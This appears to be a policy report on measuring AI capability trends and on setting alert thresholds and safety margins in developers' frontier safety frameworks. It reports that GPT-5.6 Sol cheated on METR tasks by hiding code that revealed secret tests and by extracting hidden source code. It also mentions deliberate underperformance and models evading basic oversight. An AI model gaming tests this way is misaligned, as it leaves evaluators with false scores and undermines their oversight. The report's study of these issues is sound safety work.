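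Agreement between several measures makes a trend more credible. Epoch AI found a speed-up in three aggregate measures, but not in WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It cautions that the three are concentrated in programming and mathematics, the fields best suited to training with automatic checks. It also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, so it could have missed a real change of pace there.

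An index can still reveal a change that no single demonstration would. METR spent 11 weeks studying how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Several of the models behind this result were unreleased. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can check little of the reasoning. The finding also came about a year after the acceleration began. Evaluators need several new models before they can distinguish a steeper trend from one good result.

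### How earlier forecasts turned out

A trend is useful as a warning only if its forecasts are roughly right, or at least not too late. Pimpale and colleagues made unusually specific forecasts in early 2025, so we can check some of them.

They first fitted a straight line to the ratings over time of leading models on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers without knowing which is which. This gave an expected rating for any future date, and they then fitted an S-shaped curve to predict a benchmark score from that rating. When they tested the method on past results from 38 models, its typical error for leading models was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for a curve that predicted scores directly from release dates. Some of these tests looked only two months ahead, though, so they were weak evidence about forecasts for the following year.

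Pimpale and colleagues made separate forecasts for low and high elicitation. For the low forecast, they used 17 models in a simple scaffold with three tools and a limit of 50 messages. For the high forecast, they added the best published results, which usually came from scaffolds other teams had designed for the benchmark. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified, a vetted set of software repair tasks, in the simple scaffold and 62% in the best public one.

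For January 2026, Pimpale and colleagues predicted scores on SWE-bench Verified of 54% with low elicitation and 87% with high elicitation. In November 2025, Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, six points below the high-elicitation forecast. The benchmark's developers, who run every model in the same minimal scaffold, recorded about 74% for that model, twenty points above the low-elicitation forecast. The high-elicitation forecast was therefore fairly good, but the low-elicitation forecast was much too low. The gap between the two recorded scores was about seven points, compared with the 33 predicted.

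The likely reason, which they had given in advance, was that their method ignored the new reasoning models. This episode also supports the main assumption behind best-case testing. In early 2025, scoring 62% on this benchmark took an elaborate scaffold, but within a year a better model scored higher with a minimal one.

The other forecasts are harder to judge. For Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks, Pimpale and colleagues predicted 55% and 66%. Anthropic reported 76.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in autumn 2025, but the model had ten attempts at each task. For RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, Pimpale and colleagues expected models to match the expert baseline around December 2026, with an interval from August 2025 to May 2033. The wide interval fairly reflects the uncertainty, but it gives little guidance for planning safeguards.

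The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has had more trouble with its trend for cyberattacks. It estimates the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, using small, self-contained problems such as exploiting a flaw in a website. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised that to 4.7 months. Two new models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded both trends, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

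By a rough calculation, the revisions would have changed a planner's forecast by more than a year. AISI gives Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. Reaching eight hours would take about five doublings. A planner would have expected this around the end of 2028 with a doubling time of eight months, or in late summer 2027 with 4.7 months. By May 2026, Mythos Preview had completed all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more, on every attempt. Six tasks are too few to establish a horizon, and a single model may lie above or below its trend. But a planner using either estimate would have expected this level of performance more than a year too late.

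To check whether its February estimate depended on any one model, AISI had left out each in turn, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. That range was much too narrow as a guide to the future, because it measured how well a line fitted the existing models, not whether the next ones would follow it.

A smaller forecast also underestimated progress. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* covers tasks that models must do without first writing out their reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, the researchers had predicted that models' time horizon on these tasks might pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. They now estimate that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, probably has a time horizon of 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because the model solved so much of their test.

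In these cases, trends correctly implied that abilities would grow quickly. The dates they predicted were less reliable, and the worst errors were predictions that abilities would arrive later than they did. A planner who uses a trend as a warning should therefore prepare for the fastest plausible doubling time rather than the central estimate.

### When the tasks run out

A test can locate a model's limit only if it contains tasks that the model fails. When a model succeeds at nearly all the longest tasks, a horizon of 20 hours and one of 60 may fit the results almost equally well. This is why the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 extends much further above the estimate than below it. The estimate was twice that of GPT-5.2, the previous leader, released only two months earlier. Lee points out that this jump, which many readers took as a sign of acceleration, could also be a statistical artifact.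 He quotes David Rein of METR: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

Researchers call this problem saturation. Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, but METR timed people on only five of them, and the lengths of the others are estimates. When METR added Mythos Preview to its series in May 2026, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

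AISI has timed people on just over a third of its cyber tasks. It limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens because, without the limit, the models succeed too often for it to calculate their time horizons. The limit keeps the comparison between models fair, but it also makes the published trend understate what the models can do.

### How cheating changed the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol

Scoring can make an even larger difference than the shortage of long tasks. In June, METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected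 answer.

METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that this would put GPT-5.6 roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos. But a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so this result may understate its ability. Counting the cheating runs as successes gives the model credit for work it did not do. Leaving them out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that determine where the curve falls.

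METR considers none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones in software and research and could not fully automate AI research. It based these conclusions on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

That conclusion may well be right, but its reliance on the trend is a weak point. An early-warning test is most valuable when a model is well above the trend, and an evaluator who assumes a new model is close to the trend cannot detect this. Weeks earlier, AISI had reported two models that broke its own trend.

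The cheating was also informative. A security team would want to know that a model can extract hidden source code from a system it was supposed to leave alone. Under METR's standard rule, such a run lowers the model's score, and readers learn about the ability only because METR also described the incidents.

### How well the tasks represent real work

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that trends built on neatly specified, automatically scored tasks greatly overstate what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is growing.

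OpenAI's internal figures give this argument some support. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 23% of real research tasks of two to four hours in March 2026, and 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. On METR's tasks, however, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached a horizon of 12 hours by February, which means it succeeded more than half the time at anything shorter. The gap is large, though the comparison is only approximate because the companies, tasks and methods differ.

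Performance also varied with the type of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users. In new tasks from METR's November update, models had to design evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Newsroom America reports that Sayash Kapoor, whose team ran the CRUX experiments, welcomed these more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

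Naam's criticism matters more for original research, which depends on judgment, than for break-ins, where success is usually obvious. Even for break-ins, AISI warns that its small problems test only some of the skills a real attack requires, and that its results do not show how models would perform against defended systems.

OpenAI's figures are also averages, and they show a clear trend. This supports averaging over better tasks rather than giving up averages.

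### Are the tasks at fault, or the averaging?

Defenders of aggregate results can reply that most of these problems, including short tasks, missing human times and exploitable scoring, are faults in a particular set of tasks that evaluators can repair. METR's January update, for example, raised the number of long tasks from 14 to 31, which reduced the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. Fithian's curves predict results better than METR's, and his plots show where human time is a poor guide to difficulty. AISI is building harder exercises with active defences.

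An agent can cheat in a single long best-case demonstration as easily as in a benchmark. But when a benchmark has hundreds of runs, evaluators can at least measure how often cheating occurs and recalculate the result without it.

The reply is largely convincing, but repairs take time and money. Timing two specialists on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours, before any model was tested. If horizons double every four months and a new set of tasks takes a year to build, horizons will have grown eightfold by the time it is ready. Evaluators who want to keep measuring the limit must therefore build tasks far too hard for current models, without knowing whether those tasks will be informative.

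Averaging also creates a problem that better tasks would not solve. A warning usually concerns a particular ability, such as breaking into a certain kind of network, and a model can acquire that ability without much change in its average score. Pimpale and colleagues cite a study by David Owen, who found that he could predict overall performance on a large collection of tasks but not performance on individual ones. A government can therefore use a trend to see that cyber abilities are growing quickly and to estimate the rate, but AISI acknowledges that the trend cannot establish when AI will reach any particular capability threshold.

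## The case for preset triggers with a safety margin

Even if a trend shows that cyber abilities are growing quickly, developers still have to decide when to act. They can decide after they see the results, or they can choose beforehand which results will lead to which actions.

A developer that takes the second course first sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which it believes stronger safeguards are necessary. It then sets a lower alert threshold and commits to a response if a test result reaches it, such as closer testing or work on safeguards. The distance between the two thresholds is the safety margin. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published safety policies and includes capability thresholds among the elements those policies share.

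### Reasons to decide beforehand

Safeguards take time to build. A company may have to train the model to refuse certain requests, set up monitoring, tighten the protection of the model's files, and test whether all this works. If the company starts this work only when a test shows the dangerous ability, it will have a finished model and no safeguards. Test results are also only a lower bound on what a model can do, so a model that tests just below the dangerous level may already be above it.

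A commitment also helps protect the decision from pressure. When a worrying result arrives, the company has usually paid for training and may be weeks from release, which gives it a strong reason to find fault with the test. METR warned in a 2024 example evaluation protocol that developers who write new tests after crossing a threshold could design them to give the result they want. A preset trigger doesn't prevent this, but it lets outsiders see that the company has changed its rule.

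A lower level is also easier to measure. METR has timed people on very few of its longest tasks, so evaluators can judge more confidently whether a model has reached five hours than whether it has reached twenty.

Finally, an early alert allows a mild first response. METR's protocol recommends very conservative thresholds for a first round of tests. If a model reaches one, the developer would often just delay the planned step and build better tests, instead of immediately adding protections against a risk that may not exist.

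### Kinds of trigger

The simplest trigger is a score on a proxy test, a task that resembles the dangerous activity but is safe and cheap to run. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) relies on automated proxy tests and gives each an "indicative threshold", a score chosen in advance as a sign that a model may have reached a dangerous level. OpenAI can run these tests on every new model, but a proxy may be easier or harder than the real activity. OpenAI's biological tests measure, for example, how well a model can troubleshoot laboratory work, which is only one part of making a weapon.

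OpenAI has since proposed a much more general proxy in *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), which suggests basing shared industry thresholds on perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. It changes smoothly during training, which makes it convenient for setting a series of thresholds. But it does not show whether a model can, for example, break into a power grid, so someone would still have to work out which dangers correspond to which values.

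A first success on a hard task is more direct evidence of danger. The hardest example in METR's protocol is to find a flaw in a network, write a worm that exploits it, and turn the network into a botnet, a group of hijacked computers under one attacker's control. METR estimates that tasks of this kind take about 128 hours of skilled work. One genuine success would matter even if the model's average score hardly moved. But the rule must fix the number of attempts, because a rare success is far more likely in a hundred attempts than in five.

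Experts can also raise an alert when they cannot rule out a dangerous capability. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced such a judgement about Astra, a model then in development, based on internal tests and expert assessments. This kind of trigger reverses the burden of proof, because weak evidence of safety is enough to set it off. That gives a company a reason to build better tests. But outsiders can't easily check the judgement, and two groups of experts may disagree about what they can rule out.

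A precursor is an ability a model would need before it could do something worse. For the risk that a model undermines human control, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses the ability to discover relevant details of the setting in which the model runs and get around basic oversight. A model that can do neither would have difficulty evading its operators for long. OpenAI similarly watches for "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. The weakness of a precursor trigger is that it depends on the lesser ability appearing first, and critics dispute that it does.

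Some precursors are very general. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies whose models are behind the leading ones, begins with cheap preliminary tests and includes a threshold for general capability. A small company can then postpone expensive tests for biological or cyber risks until its models are capable enough to justify them.

The remaining triggers, a jump in training compute and the passage of time, normally lead to new tests. A developer knows how much compute it plans to use before it trains a model, so it can schedule a test before the ability exists. But compute has become a less reliable guide. OpenAI noted in 2025 that advances in reasoning could produce new capabilities with less training than before. A time limit covers improvements that need no new training, such as a better scaffold for a model already in use.

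These triggers fail in different circumstances, so a developer can reasonably combine them. For example, a compute rule would miss a new scaffold that needs little compute, but a test every three months might catch it.

### How the company frameworks set the alert

Google DeepMind is the most explicit about early warning. Its framework places alert thresholds "marginally earlier" than its critical capability levels, which concern severe harm, in case a model reaches one of those levels before the next full assessment. The company tries to test each model with the scaffolds and computing budgets that people will probably use with it. If progress becomes too fast for the margin, the company may test more often or move the alert thresholds.

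The framework gives no figure for the margin and no test score that sets off an alert. An outsider can check whether the company has a procedure, but not whether a particular result should have triggered it.

In April 2026, Google DeepMind added "tracked capability levels" for dangers that are significant but less than severe. The level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons covers a model that would help people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of an attack with such weapons. These levels give the company a point at which to apply safeguards before a model reaches the critical level.

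OpenAI's framework has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model can reach the High threshold by being able to automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

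OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use. Its evaluators therefore use the strongest settings, the best scaffolds, and a version of the model that almost never refuses for safety reasons. When automated tests are not enough, the company can order a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attempt by human experts to draw out the ability being tested. An internal Safety Advisory Group then weighs all the evidence, so a score above the indicative threshold is not enough on its own to conclude that the model has that ability.

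This flexibility helps when a test is faulty. But the critical commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the framework gives no details of the capability evaluations. OpenAI sets indicative thresholds in advance, but readers cannot learn from the framework what they are.

The levels for AI research are a special problem for early warning because Google DeepMind and OpenAI both define them partly by what has already happened. Google DeepMind's first critical level requires that people have used a model to speed up AI development and that progress has become substantially faster than in the past. One of OpenAI's two tests for its Critical level is that a model produces a generation's worth of improvement in about four weeks, a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and that this pace continues for several months. After three months, there would already have been about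 three generations of improvement. OpenAI calls this test a "lagging indicator". Its other test, a leading indicator, is a research agent better than any human scientist, but that would also be a late sign.

Google DeepMind does have better evidence in this field than in others. It can draw on its own experience of how much its models help with AI research, because it doesn't expect anyone else to try harder to use them for that. Attackers, by contrast, may put much more effort than the company does into eliciting a cyber capability.

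The clearest published numbers come from the first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023. It called for new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) and every three months. It set the safety margin at a factor of six so that training could continue safely during the tests. The second version, from October 2024, kept the fourfold rule and lengthened the interval to six months. A later version gave no number for the margin, and allowed the company to deploy a model under its existing safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds.

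### What happens after an alert

An alert has little value unless it changes what the company does, and here the frameworks have become more flexible over time.

In the first version of its framework, from 2024, Google DeepMind said that if a model reached the evaluation thresholds before safeguards were ready, the company would pause further deployment or development, or take other steps such as more precise tests. The current version calls for an analysis and a response plan. Most plans will focus on safeguards, but if the company judges the risk acceptable and the model still far from the critical level, the plan may include updating the alert threshold.

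Raising an alert threshold can be right if every new model sets off the alert and closer study always finds the danger to be distant, because staff will otherwise stop taking the alert seriously. But the company makes this decision itself, when a higher threshold would be most convenient. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary that welcomes the new tracked levels, objects that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability. One remedy would be for the company to publish the old threshold, the new one and the evidence for the change.

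OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before the company deploys a High model, and work on them begins when a model appears likely to cross the threshold. For a Critical model, it also requires safeguards during development. The 2025 version did not specify these safeguards, but it required OpenAI to halt further development until the company had specified them. OpenAI also promised to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level.

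In August 2026, OpenAI was still rewriting its Preparedness Framework as its models approached or crossed thresholds that largely date from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI had set the thresholds in advance but had left much of what it would do when a model reached them to be decided later.

Anthropic has moved furthest from its original plan. It first promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI policy research organisation. In February 2026, Anthropic released the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2026). Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that month that the company had dropped the promise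 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is organised around a roadmap of safety goals, regular risk reports, external review of those reports, and recommendations for the whole industry. Thresholds remain, but they can change between reports. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) describes updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Much of the report is an argument built from separate claims, such as that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.

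A reasoned argument can include evidence that a fixed threshold leaves out. But it is a weaker commitment, because a company can usually find some argument for going ahead, and readers must judge a long report instead of checking whether a score crossed the threshold.

### What the EU code requires

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to set criteria in advance for which risks they will accept, and to apply those criteria with a safety margin. The margin must allow for tests that don't bring out a model's full ability, improvements after the assessment, and safeguards that people get around.

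The code calls for up-to-date elicitation methods, including fine-tuning, better scaffolds and larger computing budgets. Evaluators must at least match what realistic attackers could do and try to prevent a model from deliberately underperforming. Signatories also schedule lighter tests at trigger points they define themselves, for example by time or training compute.

The code doesn't set the size of the margin, so two signatories could measure the same model, choose different margins and reach different decisions. The code has still influenced company practice. Google DeepMind's framework now lists later capability improvements and circumvented safeguards among the factors in its risk assessments, and OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework in May to explain how its practices align with the code and a similar Californian law.

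### METR's example protocol

METR's 2024 protocol shows how a developer could turn test results into a decision with less discretion. METR designed it for risks from AI systems that act autonomously, and wanted a small team to be able to carry it out in about a month for a few million dollars.

The team first improves the model's prompts, tools and training on practice tasks. It stops when it thinks another team could not quickly and predictably do better. It then runs the model on hidden tasks, with a computing budget for each task of at least twice what the human labour would cost. Someone reads the failed runs to check whether a broken tool or an unclear instruction caused the failures.

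The score comes from an older method than the curve METR now fits. METR sorts tasks into seven levels, numbered 0 to 6, where level 0 covers tasks of one to four minutes and each further level covers tasks four times as long. The evaluator averages the success rates within each level and adds up the seven averages to get a total, L. The horizon in hours is then

H = 4^L / 60

In one of METR's examples, the success rates are 100%, 94%, 80%, 50%, 10%, 0% and 0%. They add up to 3.34, which gives a horizon of 1.7 hours.

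Another example shows why a single score can make a poor trigger. An agent that succeeds at 20% of month-long tasks but is mediocre at much shorter ones gets a horizon of 2.8 hours. An agent that is very good at tasks of up to a day's work but never completes anything longer gets 8.2 hours. An alert set at five hours would catch the second agent and miss the first, although only the first has finished a month-long task. A developer could add a separate trigger for a first success at the highest levels.

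Before comparing the score with the threshold, the team adjusts it for improvements that could follow, such as a larger training run or months of work on elicitation. The team must also account for measurement error. If the developer has promised to be 95% confident that a model is below the threshold, the whole 95% interval has to lie below it. Otherwise, the team runs more tests or treats the model as having crossed. Under this rule, GPT-5 could set off an alert with a five-hour threshold even though METR's central estimate of its time horizon was 3.6 hours, because the interval ran from two to eight hours.

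METR offered a threshold of a one-hour horizon, which it called very conservative. Below that, it seemed unlikely that using the model, releasing it, or building a successor with four times the effective compute would carry more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached one hour in February 2025, as measured by METR's later method. METR had set the threshold at a level where it could still confidently call a model safe and left the range above for better tests, so reaching it doesn't mean the model was dangerous.

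### How much a model can improve after the test

A safety margin must cover any capability that other people can add to a model after testing. METR tried to measure this in 2024 with a series of agents based on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. It gave them 195 fairly easy tasks, such as repairing a server, building a simple website and answering research questions, with up to 500,000 tokens per task.

The base version of GPT-4, trained only to predict text, succeeded at about 5% of the tasks. The June 2023 version, which OpenAI had trained further, succeeded at about 30%. METR gives the gain as 26 percentage points, roughly as much as its best agent gained from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4. METR then added better tools and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, that picked the best of eight possible actions at each step. The success rate rose to 38%, but this increase was not statistically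 significant.

METR tentatively concluded that it isn't easy to make a model much more capable once its developer has trained it competently to act as an agent. The experiment could have missed larger gains, because METR had only limited access to GPT-4 for fine-tuning and did not focus on dangerous abilities, for which OpenAI had probably not trained the model. It could also have exaggerated the gains, because METR chose tasks that suited these agents and spent only a day or two trying to get good results from the base model.

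Davidson and colleagues had found larger effects in 2023, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They reviewed published techniques such as tool use, better prompts and choosing the best of several answers, and estimated how much more training compute would have produced the same improvement. Most techniques were equivalent to more than five times as much training compute, and some to more than twenty times. The figure that the AI Security Institute cites in its elicitation protocol comes from this research.

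By that measure, Anthropic's original sixfold margin was small. A model just below the alert threshold at one test could grow fourfold in effective compute before the next, leaving a margin of only 1.5 times. A single new technique equivalent to a fivefold increase in effective compute would exceed that. Testing every three months reduced the danger, provided that Anthropic's evaluators already knew the technique.

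Both studies are dated, because they concern models that developers had hardly trained to use tools. More recent scores point to a smaller gap, at least in software repair. On SWE-bench Verified, a better setup added 29 points to the score of Claude 3.5 Sonnet but only about seven to that of Claude Opus 4.5. Part of the change is a ceiling effect, since Opus 4.5 already scored 74% and had less room to improve. Even so, the better setup removed 43% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's failures and about 27% of Opus 4.5's, so the gap does seem to have narrowed. But developers train their models heavily for software repair, and the gap may still be wide for attacks that they train them to refuse.

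### How large the margin should be

If ability grows by regular doublings, the time between an alert and the danger is

time = doubling time × log2(danger level / alert level)

Suppose a company thinks a model becomes dangerous when it can complete 20-hour tasks, and sets its alert at five-hour tasks, two doublings earlier. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated for cyber tasks in February 2026, the company has 9.4 months between the alert and the danger level, but only 90 days if it doubles every 45 days. The measured pace depends partly on how many tokens the test allows, so planners can easily choose a doubling time that is too long.

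The company cannot count on all of that time, because it may not notice right away that a model has reached the alert level. Suppose it tests every three months, and a model is just below five hours on the day of a test. At the slower doubling time, the company would still have more than six months left when it next tests, but at a 45-day doubling time, a model would already be at the danger level by then.

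A better method starts with how much warning the company needs. Suppose it tests every three months, takes one month to study the result and needs three months to build safeguards, or seven months in all. The table shows how low the alert level must be to give that much warning before a danger level of 20 hours. It includes the 89-day doubling time that METR reported for models since 2024.

| Doubling time | Time from a 5-hour alert to 20-hour tasks | Alert level that gives seven months |
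|---|---|---|
| 4.7 months | 9.4 months | 7.1 hours |
| 89 days | 5.9 months | 3.8 hours |
| 45 days | 3 months | 45 minutes |

These alert levels assume that the test measures everything the model can do. If an attacker with a better scaffold could double the model's horizon, the company must halve the alert levels, which lowers the one in the last row to about 23 minutes. The leading models passed that level by early 2025, so no alert could now give seven months' notice. The company would have to respond faster instead, by testing every month and building the safeguards before any alert.

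Models also improve in jumps. A jump as large as the one METR estimated between GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 can use up half of a two-doubling margin before anyone has tested the new model. The danger level is uncertain too, because nobody has shown that a model could do severe harm once it can handle 20-hour tasks, rather than 10-hour or 40-hour ones. If the true level is 10 hours, the margin is only one doubling.

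### When a false alarm is worth its cost

A wider margin gives earlier warnings but causes more false alarms. Whether the earlier warnings are worth the extra false alarms depends on how much harm a late or missed warning would do compared with a false alarm.

Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous. Suppose an unnecessary response costs C, and failing to respond to a real danger costs R times as much. If the response works, acting is better on average when p × R × C is greater than (1 - p) × C. This is true when

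p > 1 / (1 + R)

If a missed danger does 50 times as much harm as a false alarm, the company should act once p passes 1/51, or about 2%. The threshold is about 9% for a ratio of 10 and 0.1% for a ratio of 1,000. If the response would prevent only half the damage, a ratio of 50 is effectively 25, and the threshold rises to almost 4%.

This calculation helps explain the "cannot rule out" trigger, under which a company may restrict a model that its experts think is probably safe. If the experts put the chance of danger at 5% and the ratio is anywhere near 50, restricting the model has the smaller expected loss.

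Most alerts from a good system may therefore be false. If ten of a thousand models are dangerous, a test might raise an alert for nine of them and for 99 of the 990 harmless ones. Only nine of the 108 alerts, or about 8%, would be real, but this is well above the 2% at which responding becomes worthwhile. Responding to every alert would lead to 99 false alarms and one missed dangerous model, which is as bad as 50 more false alarms, for a total of 149. Never responding would miss all ten dangerous models, which is as bad as 500 false alarms.

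The trigger probability should differ between responses. A month of closer testing costs much less than a cancelled release, so a much smaller probability justifies it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the extra computing for OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%, which is expensive but far cheaper than abandoning a model. A company could therefore set a series of alerts, with the first leading to more tests and the last to a pause.

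The weakest part of the calculation is p, because experts have to turn a test score into a probability with little past experience to guide them. If the limit is 2%, an expert who estimates 1% and one who estimates 4% are recommending opposite actions, and neither could easily prove the other wrong. The calculation is still useful because it shows what they disagree about. If both estimate 4% and one still opposes acting, they must disagree about the costs or about how well the response would work.

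### Who should set the costs

At present the companies mostly decide for themselves how much weight to give these consequences, usually without stating the weights. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. Google DeepMind leaves the decision to what it calls the appropriate governance function. Anthropic has given a larger role to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint members of the company's board. Anthropic says that since April 2026 the trust has been able to request external reviews of risk reports and has had to approve the company's choice of reviewers.

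A company has good information about what a delay would cost it, but it would not bear most of the harm from a missed danger. Suppose that harm is 50 times the cost of a delay, and the company would bear only a tenth of it, through lawsuits and lost customers. The company's own loss would then be only five times the cost of a delay, so it would wait until the probability of danger reached about 17% before acting. Managers who weigh costs the way companies normally do could make this choice without being reckless.

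Competition pushes in the same direction. OpenAI says that pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it often makes such decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. Its framework allows it to lower its requirements if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, though it must announce this and stay more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind also considers what other public models can do. Each rule is reasonable on its own, since one company's caution achieves little when the same ability is available elsewhere, but together they let the least careful developer influence other developers' thresholds.

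METR's protocol separates risk tolerance, the probability of catastrophe that people are willing to accept, from the technical questions of how dangerous a given score is and how much a model might still improve. Engineers and security experts are best placed to answer the technical questions, but they have no special authority over risk tolerance, because the risk falls on people who never agreed to take it. METR also wanted outside evaluators to be able to check the result, and wanted it to depend on as few judgement calls by a small group as possible.

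In METR's example of a risk tolerance, each company should impose less than a 1% risk of catastrophe over its lifetime. If ten companies each came close to that limit, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be almost 10%. Only a government or an agreement among the companies could set a limit on the total risk. OpenAI itself writes that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence.

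A public body would also make mistakes. Its officials may overestimate the danger because people will blame them for a disaster but hardly notice when a useful product comes a year late. False alarms also harm others besides the companies, such as a hospital waiting for a tool that could find flaws in its network. A regulator could reduce some of these problems by publishing the cost ratio it uses and asking hospitals, software maintainers and developers to challenge it before the next alert.

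## The case that evaluations cannot promise a warning

A safety margin gives useful warning only if a model shows a lesser, precursor ability before it becomes dangerous. Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that nobody can guarantee that it will. They accept that a model's success on a test proves it has an ability, and they want developers to keep testing. But they don't accept a clean test result as proof that the next model will be safe to train.

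### What a warning depends on

If a model lacks the precursor a developer is watching for, the developer assumes the danger is still some way off and allows a certain amount of further training before the next test.

This plan depends on three premises. There must be a precursor that evaluators can measure and that appears before the dangerous ability. The gap between the two must be long enough for the developer to build safeguards. Evaluators must also test often enough for at least one test to fall within that gap.

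The first premise is plausible in some cases. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, suggest that a model will probably be able to do basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door. But they know of no good method for establishing such an order in general. People usually learn simple skills before difficult ones, but an AI system learns from different material and may be able to do a dangerous task without the skill evaluators chose to test.

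The size of the gap is also hard to predict. A better algorithm or scaffold can close it without more training compute, so a developer cannot rely on compute to measure it.

### Tests too far apart, and no precursor at all

In the first of Barnett and Thiergart's two failure cases, the precursor appears first, but the dangerous ability follows before the next scheduled test. Suppose the gap between the two is two months and the developer tests every six months. If the precursor is equally likely to appear at any time between tests, the chance that a test falls within the gap is one in three. If the developer also needs a month to put safeguards in place, the chance of a useful warning is one in six.

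Monthly tests would solve this problem, because they would always leave at least a month of warning. But a developer can choose the right interval only if it knows roughly how wide the gap is. Otherwise it has to test as often as it can and hope that is enough.

More frequent testing would not help in the second case, in which the precursor and the dangerous ability appear together. This could happen if a third factor produces both. For example, evaluators might treat finding software flaws as a precursor to exploiting them, when both depend on how well a model keeps track of a very large program. If a new training method greatly improves that skill, the next model may gain both abilities at once, leaving no intermediate model to test.

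A better elicitation method can have the same effect without a new model. Project Naptime's scaffold raised GPT-4 Turbo's single-attempt score on CyberSecEval 2 from 5% to 71%. If a developer had set an alert at 20% and a danger level at 60%, the same model would have crossed both at once.

Barnett and Thiergart add that a model can learn missing skills from the material it is working with. A model that narrowly fails a test of each component of an attack might therefore carry out the whole attack. Evaluators also can't choose a precursor for a danger that nobody has thought of. For instance, a language model also trained on genetic data might identify biological threats that human experts had missed.

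These failures matter less for misuse by outsiders than for systems that might act against their developers' wishes. To prevent misuse, the developer can test the finished model thoroughly and decide not to release it. If earlier evaluations missed a precursor, the developer has less time to prepare, but the public is still safe if the final test is good and nobody steals the model. A misaligned system, however, could do harm during training or internal use, before the final test.

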